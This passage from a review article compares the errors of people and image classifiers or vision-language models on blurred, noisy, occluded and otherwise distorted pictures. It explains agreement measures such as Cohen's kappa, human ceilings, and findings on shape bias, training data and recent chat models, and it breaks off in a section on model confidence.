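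Their measure, misclassification agreement, again uses Cohen's kappa, but applies it to the categories the observers chose for images they both got wrong. Suppose the pair with 17 shared errors gave the same wrong answer on 9 of them, or 53%. If both spread their wrong answers evenly over 16 categories, they would match by chance on about 6%. Misclassification agreement is then (0.53 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or 0.50. One more or one fewer matching answer would change it by 0.06, so it is even more sensitive to small samples than κ.

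The two measures can give different results. Xu and colleagues found many pairs of observers with a high κ and a low misclassification agreement, mostly on badly distorted images where both had low accuracy. They found the reverse mostly where accuracy was high and there were few shared errors to compare. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of the first kind. When photographs had very little contrast, people agreed closely on which ones they could recognise but hardly at all on what to call the others. Presumably a faint picture is either visible or not, and people who cannot see it guess.

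Liu, Wei and colleagues show the same sort of agreement as a grid in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*. The rows are one observer's wrong answers and the columns are the other's, so identical mistakes fall on the diagonal. They compared three sets of human labels for photographs in ten categories with 13 classifiers trained on such labels, mistakes included. The diagonal was strong for pairs of classifiers, mild for pairs of human label sets and weak for mixed pairs. The classifiers were more accurate (84.5 to 90.0%) than the people whose labels they had learned from (about 82%), and they did not reproduce those people's mistakes.

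Researchers often lack two observers' answers to the same images and may have only a confusion matrix for each observer, a table that counts how often each true category received each answer. They usually compare two such tables by listing the cells in the same order and correlating the counts. This shows whether both observers mix up the same categories. But correct answers fall on the diagonal of both tables, so any two accurate observers will look alike unless the researcher leaves the diagonal out. The tables also don't show which images each observer got wrong. If two observers each label ten of 50 cats as dogs, those counts match even if the observers never mislabel the same cat.

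Class-level error divergence, also from the 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, deals with the diagonal by counting only wrong answers. For each true category i, it turns each observer's wrong answers into a set of proportions, after adding half a count to every cell so that small samples do not produce zeros. It then measures how far apart the two sets are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical proportions and greatest when they have no answers in common. The total is

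CLED = Σ wᵢ × JSDᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of errors the two observers made on category i. Higher values mean less similar errors. Because the weights are raw counts, the total grows with the number of errors, and values from large and small tests are not directly comparable.

The measure's main advantage is that the two observers need not have seen the same images, so researchers can use old published tables, or compare people's errors on blurred photographs with their errors on noisy ones. It also ranked pairs of observers in much the same order as misclassification agreement did, so researchers can use it instead when answers to individual images are missing, though it cannot show that two observers made the same mistake on the same image.

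### Kinds of error in speech

An answer in a speech test is a string of words, so researchers can compare two answers in more than one way. One way is to align each transcript with the spoken words, as for word error rate, mark each spoken word as right or wrong, and calculate κ over the words.

The invented hospital sentence, "The nurse moved the morning dose to half past nine", shows what this misses. The listener who left gaps and the recogniser that wrote a fluent but false message each got five of the ten words right. Both got the first "the", "nurse", "half" and "past", and both missed "morning", "dose", "to" and "nine". They match on eight words out of ten where chance would give five, so κ is 0.6. Ten words are far too few for a real estimate, but κ would be just as high in a longer test with the same pattern, even though one transcript is incomplete and the other is misleading. The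 calculation also leaves out the recogniser's extra word, "about", because it corresponds to no spoken word.

Splitting the errors into substitutions, deletions and insertions shows the difference, because all of the listener's errors are deletions and none of the recogniser's are. Comparing each type's share of an observer's errors works even when the observers' totals differ. The observers do not have to be tested on the same recordings, but it is safer if they are, because some recordings may cause more deletions than others.

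The measure is still coarse, because near misses and inventions can both count as substitutions. Researchers have to look at the words themselves to tell them apart. Cooke and colleagues did this when they searched for shared mishearings, an approach similar to misclassification agreement. Researchers can also correlate two observers' word error rates across recordings to see whether they struggle with the same ones, though a few transcripts with very high error rates can dominate the result. For any of these measures, a bootstrap should draw whole recordings rather than single words, because errors within a sentence tend to occur together.

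| Measure | Question it answers | Needs the same items? | Least useful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | Do both fail on the same items? | Yes | Accuracies differ widely, or one observer hardly ever errs |
| Correlation of item scores | Does the model have trouble with the items that many people miss? | Yes | Few people answered each item |
| Misclassification agreement | When both fail, do they give the same wrong answer? | Yes | There are few shared errors |
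| Correlation of confusion matrices | Do both mix up the same categories? | No | Correct answers stay in the tables |
| Class-level error divergence | How different are the wrong answers for each category? | No | Tests differ in size |
| Substitutions, deletions and insertions | Does the observer replace, drop or add words? | No | Mishearings and inventions need telling apart |

### The human ceiling

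Researchers measure κ between pairs of people on the same items and use it as the standard for machines. This human ceiling is usually well below 1, because people differ in eyesight and attention and guess differently. A κ of 0.3 between a model and a person might therefore be no lower than the κ between two people.

Agreement between people also varies a great deal from pair to pair. Athreya and Malladi used the answers of ten people who had named objects from 80 black silhouettes. The 45 pairs had an average κ of 0.489, but single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A standard based on only two or three people could easily be far too low or too high.

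Athreya and Malladi scored each model against all ten people together. This could make the comparison unfair, because a group's average is steadier than any one member's answers and might be easier to match. To check this, they scored each person against the other nine and got an average of 0.487, almost the same as before. Individual scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. The highest-scoring models, at 0.54 to 0.59, agreed with the group better than the average person did, but no better than the person who agreed with it most.

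Some researchers divide the agreement between model and person by the human ceiling, which is the agreement between people. In the 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, this puts different distortions on one scale. A model with an agreement of 0.2 where people reach 0.4 scores the same as one with 0.1 where people reach 0.2. The ratio becomes erratic when people barely agree with one another, because the divisor is then close to zero. Xu and colleagues left out the distortions on which people were only guessing.

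Studies with many participants often estimate the ceiling from split halves. Verma and colleagues randomly divided their participants into two groups, calculated the proportion of correct answers to each question in each group, and correlated the two sets of proportions. Because averages from half the participants are noisier than averages from all of them, they adjusted the correlation r upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), which turns 0.80 into 0.89, for example. They repeated the procedure over many random splits. On one of their chart tests, the ceiling was 0.89, and the best model, GPT-4V, correlated with people at 0.43.

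The adjusted figure, 0.89, is the correlation to expect between this group and another of the same size. A model could score higher. If its scores followed the true difficulty of the questions exactly, the correlation could reach 0.94, the square root of 0.89, because only the human scores would be noisy. Qian and colleagues also use split halves, dividing the correlation between two observers by the correlation between halves of each observer's data, so that noisy recordings are not mistaken for a real difference between the observers.

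A split-half ceiling is a much stricter standard than agreement between two people. Averaging over more participants removes their individual quirks, so the ceiling approaches 1 however much they disagree. It was 1.00 on two of the chart tests, which 1,135 people had taken. Most of those people would have scored below the ceiling if Verma and colleagues had scored them individually. A model below a split-half ceiling may therefore still be as close to the group as an ordinary member is. To find out, researchers need to compare the model with individual people.

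## Experiments with distorted photographs

People and image classifiers make few mistakes on clear photographs, so researchers who want to compare their mistakes have to make the pictures harder to recognize. They blur the pictures, add noise, lower the contrast or remove everything but the outlines. The networks tested from 2017 to 2022 are several generations old and their accuracy scores are outdated, but the human answers are still useful. A 2026 analysis relies on answers collected in 2021.

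### Dog breeds in blur and noise

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested how well 15 online workers and three neural networks could tell apart ten breeds of dog in photographs. They distorted the photographs with five levels of blur or five levels of random pixel noise. The networks were already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and Dodge and Karam trained a new last layer for each, using 250 clear photographs of the ten breeds. The workers browsed the same 250 photographs beforehand and could look at them again during the test, which had no time limit.

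People and networks were about equally accurate on clear photographs, but people did much better on distorted ones. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise. Under heavy distortion, the networks put most photographs into one or two breeds, whatever the pictures showed. Dodge and Karam also correlated the human and network confusion matrices, leaving out the correct answers, and found no significant relationship. This is unsurprising at the heaviest levels, because a network that gives nearly every dog the same label cannot share many confusions with people who are still trying to tell the breeds apart.

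The procedure gave people some help. Each photograph first appeared at its heaviest distortion and reappeared at a lighter level only after a wrong answer. A right answer also counted for all the lighter levels. With ten breeds, someone who guesses at random has a 10% chance of being right on the first attempt and a 19% chance of being right by the second. A network that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from a second attempt. This would exaggerate the gap under heavy distortion, but it doesn't explain why blur and noise affected people and networks in opposite ways.

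Dodge and Karam then fine-tuned the networks, or continued training them on new examples. They made one version of each network for blur and another for noise, and left half of the training pictures clear. Accuracy rose but stayed well below people's. The networks still favoured one or two breeds under heavy distortion, but much less than before.

Fine-tuning achieved more in a second experiment. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, showed eight people in a laboratory each picture for only 100 milliseconds. The pictures were of animals that are easy to tell apart, such as elephants and flamingos. The fine-tuned networks came close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion, though not at the heaviest, and their confusions became more like people's. Dodge and Karam point out that colour alone may have been enough to identify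 some of these animals. They had also found in earlier work that a network tuned on one distortion does not easily generalise to another, so the benefit of fine-tuning was narrow.

### Seventeen sets of pictures and 52 models

The 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues covers many more distortions. Five of its 17 image sets consist of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The other twelve each apply a single distortion, such as blur, noise, low contrast, false colours or rotation, usually at several strengths. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in all.

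Of the 52 models, 24 were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Such networks scan an image with small filters. The rest differed from these in training method, design or amount of training data, which went up to 940 million images. They included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match 400 million images with text. The table gives average results for six of the 52 models.

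| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

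The most accurate model, Noisy Student, beat people by a large margin overall, but its errors agreed with human errors about as little as the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. CLIP had the highest κ with people of all 52 models, but it was still well below the κ between two people.

The best models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including noise, low contrast, rotation and false colours. People still did better on the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and the mixtures of shape and texture. On the 12 sets where models did better, the more accurate models were no more likely than the others to make human-like errors. On the five where people did better, accuracy predicted κ almost perfectly, and models trained on very large datasets came closest to people.

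Unequal accuracy probably explains part of this contrast. When people were more accurate than the models, a better model was closer to human accuracy, which raised the highest κ it could reach. Once models had passed people, further gains moved them away from human accuracy. The 12 sets are therefore better evidence that people and models make different errors, because the good models were accurate enough to agree with people but still failed on different images.

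Geirhos and colleagues also compared the models with one another and found that most failed on the same sketches, whatever their design or training method. The exceptions were a few models trained on large datasets, including CLIP, whose errors on sketches agreed more with people's than with those of standard networks. Qian and colleagues later argued that the agreement among standard networks may be partly an artefact of converting 1,000 labels into 16 categories.

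### Children and networks

Large datasets had made networks more robust, so people might also be robust because they have seen a great deal. If so, young children should do badly on distorted pictures. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. The children played as a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide, and heard that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures or left them out in the rain. They saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 icons.

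Even the children aged four to six were more accurate on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. They made more mistakes than adults overall, but many of the mistakes were in particular categories. For example, they recognised 36% of the clocks in undistorted pictures, while adults recognised 97%. Noise reduced the children's accuracy about as much as it reduced adults', relative to each group's score on undistorted pictures.

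The children's errors were also like those of older people. On pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, κ averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between networks and people. People agreed more as the noise increased. The individual values are rough, because some children did not finish the test and pairs of observers were included with as few as 20 pictures in common. Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which made the test easier for people.

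The networks hardly agreed with one another either. Their average κ peaked at 0.18, at the mildest noise level. This differs from the strong agreement in the 2021 benchmark, possibly because most of these five networks were trained on different image datasets.

Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen. Even if every eye fixation counts as a new image, children aged 13 to 15 have seen about 779 million. SWAG, the only network with similar accuracy on the moderately and heavily distorted pictures, processed 7.2 billion during training, counting repeats. Children therefore seem to reach the same robustness with much less input, although successive glances at the same room aren't comparable to separate photographs from the web.

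### A scale based on human difficulty

A blur setting of 5 and a contrast of 10% have no common unit, so researchers had averaged over severity levels or chosen roughly comparable ones by eye. Xu and colleagues replaced the settings with a measure of how hard each distortion is for people, based on people's answers to 14 of the 17 image sets in the 2021 benchmark. Engineers call an image out-of-distribution when it is unlike a model's training data. Nobody can list everything a person has seen, so Xu and colleagues redefined the term to mean unusually hard for people.

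The score is a standard measure of effect size called Glass's Δ. Accuracies bunch up near 100% on easy pictures, so Xu and colleagues first convert each accuracy a to its log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). Then

Δ = (mean log-odds on distorted pictures − mean log-odds on undistorted pictures) / s

where s is the standard deviation of people's log-odds on undistorted pictures. That mean was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. A distortion that cut everyone's accuracy to 70% would score about −4.6, and one that cut it to 50% would score about −7.6. Because s comes only from undistorted pictures, every distortion is measured against the same spread. A distortion that affects some people much more than others does not look milder as a result.

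Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four curves fitted best, which gave four regimes.

| Regime | Human accuracy | Agreement between people's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Normal or close to it | Hard to judge, because errors are rare |
| Near | Moderately reduced | High on which pictures are hard, and often on the wrong answer too |
| Far | Reduced much further, at a rate that depends on the distortion | Lower and more variable |
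| Extreme | At chance | Little or none |

The far regime is the least clearly defined, probably because few of the tested settings fell there. Distortions that look nothing alike can have similar scores. For example, moderate blur is about as hard for people as a filter that removes broad areas of light and dark but keeps fine detail.

Difficulty also explained people's wrong answers better than distortion type did. Xu and colleagues used class-level error divergence to compare the wrong answers for every pair of conditions. Errors were more alike within a difficulty regime than between regimes, by 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for distortion type.

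The experiments suggest that under mild distortion of any kind, people mostly misidentify the same photographs, the ones that become ambiguous when a little information is missing. Such a photograph often suggests a particular wrong answer, so several people make the same mistake. Heavier distortion leaves less of the picture to mislead everyone in the same way, so the answer depends more on the person. The type of distortion may also matter more when the distortion is heavier, since some conditions of the same type had similar errors.

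The measure may exaggerate the effect of difficulty. It adds half a count to every cell, and when people make few mistakes in a category, these additions outweigh the observed mistakes and make any two conditions look similar. Mild distortions cause few mistakes, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the similarity.

They also scored 31 models in three families against the human ceiling, using the average of κ and misclassification agreement. Under mild distortion, vision-language models (trained on images together with text, like CLIP) and convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were. Under heavy distortion, vision-language models and vision transformers were closer to people than convolutional networks were. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and the statistical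 tests in its results section support the order given here.

One possible reason for the change is that texture and shape still go together in a mildly distorted picture, so a network that relies on texture can succeed and fail on much the same pictures as people. Heavy distortion destroys the fine detail such a network needs. For convolutional networks, κ with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and heavy noise, but this may simply be because their accuracy fell too far below that of people for κ to be any higher. Comparing the families also doesn't isolate the effect of design, because Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a vision transformer, and the vision-language models differed in both training data and training method.

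No model came close to the human ceiling overall. Some approached it on misclassification agreement under mild distortion, meaning that when they and a person both failed on a picture, they often gave the same wrong answer. But for almost every model, κ was higher between two people than between a person and the model, so one person's errors were usually a better guide to which pictures another person would get wrong than a model's errors were. The ceiling is approximate because most conditions had only four participants, and therefore six pairs of people.

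### Early and late stages of vision

If people and networks make different errors because most classifiers lack the slower stages of human vision, then people who have to answer very quickly should make errors more like those of networks. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested this in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* by showing people noisy and blurred photographs for between 8 and 267 milliseconds. A noise pattern followed each photograph, and people had 800 milliseconds to answer by touching one of eight symbols.

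People who saw a picture for 17 milliseconds were already right 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But κ had no peak at short durations and never exceeded 0.4, the level found in earlier work with longer viewing times. The researchers conclude that the difference arises early in vision. The evidence is strong but not complete, because people typically answered about 0.7 seconds after the picture appeared, which leaves time for some later processing.

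### Texture and shape

The best-known explanation is that networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape. The evidence comes from cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the usual score:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue do not count. Huber and colleagues found a shape bias of about 0.88 to 0.97 in every age group. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70 to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

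The 2021 benchmark allows a test of this explanation because it includes five versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small alterations designed to fool it. The stronger this training was, the more the network relied on shape. From the weakest training to the strongest, κ with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240, while accuracy fell slightly, from 54.5% to 50.1%. Greater reliance on shape therefore went with more human-like errors in networks of the same design. However, the strongly trained versions were less robust to ordinary distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

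*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test is unfair to both networks and people. The test's "texture" often includes colours and recognisable parts of the second object, and it covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

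Burgert and colleagues reduced one kind of visual information at a time. They showed 20 people and 12 networks 800 photographs, some intact and others altered. They disrupted shape by cutting a picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid disrupted the object's overall outline, and a fine grid also disrupted its parts. They reduced texture by smoothing the surfaces while keeping most of the edges. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

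| Observer | Large pieces shuffled | Small pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when small pieces of the photographs were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies chiefly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But it still depended on texture more than people did, losing a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while people lost only 2%.

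When small pieces of the pictures were shuffled, the same network design kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy with modern training, which suggests that the weakness is not built into convolutional networks. Part of the gain may have come from practice, because modern training often alters pictures in ways that resemble shuffling. Shuffling also creates false edges, which could confuse a network independently of the missing shape.

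Other researchers have found further problems with the cue-conflict test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that confining the conflicting texture to the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks as much as training on restyled pictures had raised it in the original test. A higher score can therefore come from changing only the background. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) questions whether people and models can reliably recognise both cues in these pictures, and proposes a benchmark that measures the use of shape and texture separately.

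### Spatial frequency

A second explanation concerns the scale of detail an observer uses. Fine lines and grain have high spatial frequencies, and broad areas of light and dark have low ones. Researchers can find which frequencies matter by adding noise to one narrow band at a time and seeing when recognition gets worst. Earlier work with letters and striped patterns had found that people use a band about one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is double its lowest.

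*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) applied this method to 14 people and 76 networks as they sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. The networks' band was more than twice as wide as the human band, which could help explain the results of Dodge and Karam. Random pixel noise affects all frequencies, so a wider band takes in more of it. Blur removes mainly fine detail, so a network still has other frequencies to use.

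The width, centre and peak noise sensitivity of a network's band together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias, so explanations based on the band and on shape bias overlap. Adversarial training made the band even wider and less like the human one, yet it made errors more human-like in the 2021 benchmark. A band of the wrong width therefore cannot fully explain why networks and people fail on different pictures.

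### Training data

Geirhos and colleagues found that the size of a model's training dataset was the strongest predictor of its κ with people. Dataset size, model design and training method together accounted for about half of the variation in κ among the 52 models. They suspect that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on the background that usually accompanies an object, and therefore fail on the same images.

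To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same pictures, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in various styles. On edge drawings, the original ResNet-50 agreed with VGG-16 at a κ of 0.68 and with the second ResNet-50 at only 0.10. On silhouettes, the values were 0.71 and 0.67. Sharing training data thus mattered much more than sharing a design on edge drawings, but only slightly more on silhouettes. Differences in accuracy may have contributed to the lower values.

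The amount of training data does not by itself explain which models resemble people. Noisy Student learned from almost as many images as CLIP but had a much lower κ. Better labels do not seem to explain CLIP's result either. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels, but it did not improve strongly on any of their measures. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method of matching images with text also did poorly on most distortions, so CLIP's advantage seems to have come from combining that method with a vision transformer.

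The kind of experience may matter as well as the amount. Huber and colleagues point out that children see a continuous stream from their own point of view, and can often touch and hear what they see. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* tests a related idea by training networks on images that imitate the development of human sight. These networks became more robust and relied more on shape, even though the largest training set had about 1.5 million images, far fewer than the datasets behind CLIP or SWAG.

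## Large vision models and vision-language models on distorted images

A model may recognise blurred objects because it generalises from clear images to blurred ones, or because it has learned from blurred images. The second explanation is hard to rule out for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images, many of them grainy, blurred or heavily compressed.

In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues raise this objection to ImageNet-C, a standard 2019 test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. They searched LAION, a collection of captioned web images used to train many large models, and easily found pictures with the same flaws. A high score on blur or noise is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on LAION can handle an unfamiliar distortion.

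### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be very rare on the web, each with five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with part of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
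- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted pictures, giving 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 benchmark, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories. Each student worked on two of the distortions, so only about six people judged each distortion. Li and colleagues also tested 58 vision models, and gave 48,000 of the pictures to two chat models from 2024, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table includes EVA-G, which had the highest average accuracy of the classifiers and had learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures.

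| Distortion (accuracy, 2025) | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
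| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

The best models matched or beat the best people. However, the best person did better than EVA-G on the first three distortions, so EVA-G's overall lead comes entirely from the last three. The 55.2% for the "best person" is the average of the top human score on each of the six distortions, so it is not one individual's score.

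Li and colleagues suspect that models do well on covered objects partly by using the background. The stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, but a visible strip of water may still suggest a boat. They also suggest that training a model to fill in hidden patches may help. If so, this part of the test is closer than it looks to the training of a model like EVA-G, which learned to fill in missing patches, even if none of its training photographs were covered in stars and circles.

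*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) also suggests that recent multimodal models sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do when describing scenes, even though these models made fewer errors of every kind than older ones.

Much higher scores are possible on most of the distortions. When Li and colleagues trained one large vision transformer on the six distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines.

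### Agreement on which pictures are hard

Error consistency (κ) between the models and people ranged from 0 to about 0.4, though a chart caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. Unequal accuracy does not fully explain the low values, because κ could still have reached 0.60 with EVA-G at 67.5% accuracy and the average person at 47.0%.

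It is harder to say how far the models fall short of human agreement. Each person saw a different set of pictures, so Li and colleagues could not measure κ between people, and there is no human benchmark for the models. People might agree with one another only moderately on pictures this strange.

The values may also overstate the agreement on individual pictures. Li and colleagues appear to have calculated κ over all the human answers together, mixing mild and severe distortions. Suppose a person and a model are both right on 90% of mildly distorted pictures and 20% of severely distorted ones, with equal numbers of each. Even if their errors are unrelated at each strength, κ over the whole set is about 0.49, because both do much worse on the severe half. A κ of 0.4 could therefore arise just because severe distortion is hard for both people and models.

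### Occluded objects and plausible mistakes

In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) appear to reach a more favourable conclusion about models. They hid parts of photographs behind circular masks, leaving between 7% and 100% of the picture visible. Twenty-seven people each sorted 896 of these pictures into 16 categories online, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. Twenty-four models classified the same pictures into the same categories.

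The vision-language models in this study were CLIP-type classifiers, not chat models. They were trained on captioned images and then on ImageNet's labels. They beat people on heavily occluded images, and they often made sensible mistakes that people also made, such as confusing dogs with bears or trucks with cars. Models trained only on images often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the image showed, perhaps because the round masks resembled parts of those objects.

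People saw each picture only briefly, and Tousi and colleagues acknowledge that this probably limited people's use of context. But Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds and still found that models did far better when shapes or stickers covered the object. Short viewing is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason models do better on hidden objects.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Li and colleagues asked whether people and models fail on the same pictures. Tousi and colleagues correlated confusion matrices, excluding correct answers, which shows whether people and models mix up the same categories but not whether they mislabel the same pictures.

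Even on confusions, the two best models reached only about half the agreement found between one person and another, and the rest were much lower. No model matched people on which categories were hard, either. The 2026 analysis by Xu and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to the same answers and also found that models were closer to people in which wrong answers they chose than in which pictures they got wrong. A wrong label may therefore look plausible to a user who could not have guessed which picture the model would get wrong.

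Tousi and colleagues credit language with making the models' errors more human-like. Captions may teach a model that dogs and bears are similar, but the classifiers received no captions during the test, so any benefit must have come from training. The amount of training data is another possible cause. One model trained on more than 100 million pictures without text was also more accurate than people, although its confusions were not much like theirs.

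### Newer chat models and silhouettes

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old. The newest models that researchers have compared with people on such images appear to be those that Athreya and Malladi tested in an August 2026 paper. They gave 45 models the 80 black silhouettes and scored them against the ten people's existing answers. Silhouettes remove all colour, texture and internal detail, leaving only the outline.

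| Observer (2026 test) | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.478 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only the first four models in the table reached the human ceiling for κ. The other 30 had a median κ of 78% of the ceiling. Higher accuracy does not necessarily make a model less human-like, as GPT-5.4 Pro shows, but it does not guarantee that a model will resemble people either.

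Newer versions were not reliably closer to people. Claude Opus 4.8 had a much lower κ than Claude Opus 4.6 at nearly the same accuracy, so the limit that accuracy places on κ cannot explain the difference. Chance may explain some of it, since there were only 80 pictures. Athreya and Malladi think how a model is trained matters more than its accuracy, but the makers of these models do not disclose enough for anyone to identify the cause.

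Agreement on silhouettes does not extend to vision in general. Athreya and Malladi also tested the models on grouping colours, counting coloured series in a chart and choosing the odd object out, and the models that did best on one task often did not do best on another. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* reports similarly uneven results from clinical vision tests given to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models easily recognised a bear from its silhouette and a banana from its outline but did badly at comparing the lengths of lines or matching unfamiliar shapes, a pattern very rarely seen in people with brain damage.

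### Naming the distortion

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether 18 models could identify the type and strength of an image's distortion. The 13,500 questions covered 27 types of distortion at five strengths, and each offered four combinations of type and strength, such as moderate Gaussian blur or very strong JPEG compression. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions.

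The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9% right in this April 2026 test, and GPT-5.4 got 51.6%. The three annotators averaged 60.2% individually, and their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time. The majority figure leaves out 23 pictures on which all three gave different answers, and it falls to about 60% if those count as wrong. The best model therefore did about as well as people on this test.

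Different distortions were difficult for people and models. The annotators recognised 83.3% of pictures that had been through noise-removal software, while the models averaged 26.2%, barely better than guessing. The 83.3% figure is unreliable because the human test had only about nine pictures per distortion, but the gap is large. The models tended to underestimate how severe a distortion was.

GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% at the mildest distortion strength and 72.9% at the strongest, so it can often identify a badly distorted picture when asked about the distortion. But in ordinary use, people ask about the picture's content, and the model has to detect the distortion unprompted.

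### Stated and internal confidence

The remaining studies examine how models respond to poor images, but none of them gave people the same test.

Two possible signs that a chat model's answer is unreliable are low stated confidence and low probabilities assigned to the words it produced. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared these signs in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, open models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Each model identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four dishes. Ferdous then repeated the test with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and resampling (shrinking a picture and enlarging it again), each at three strengths.

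Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens, or pieces of words, in the answer:

c = (1/T) Σ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image and question)

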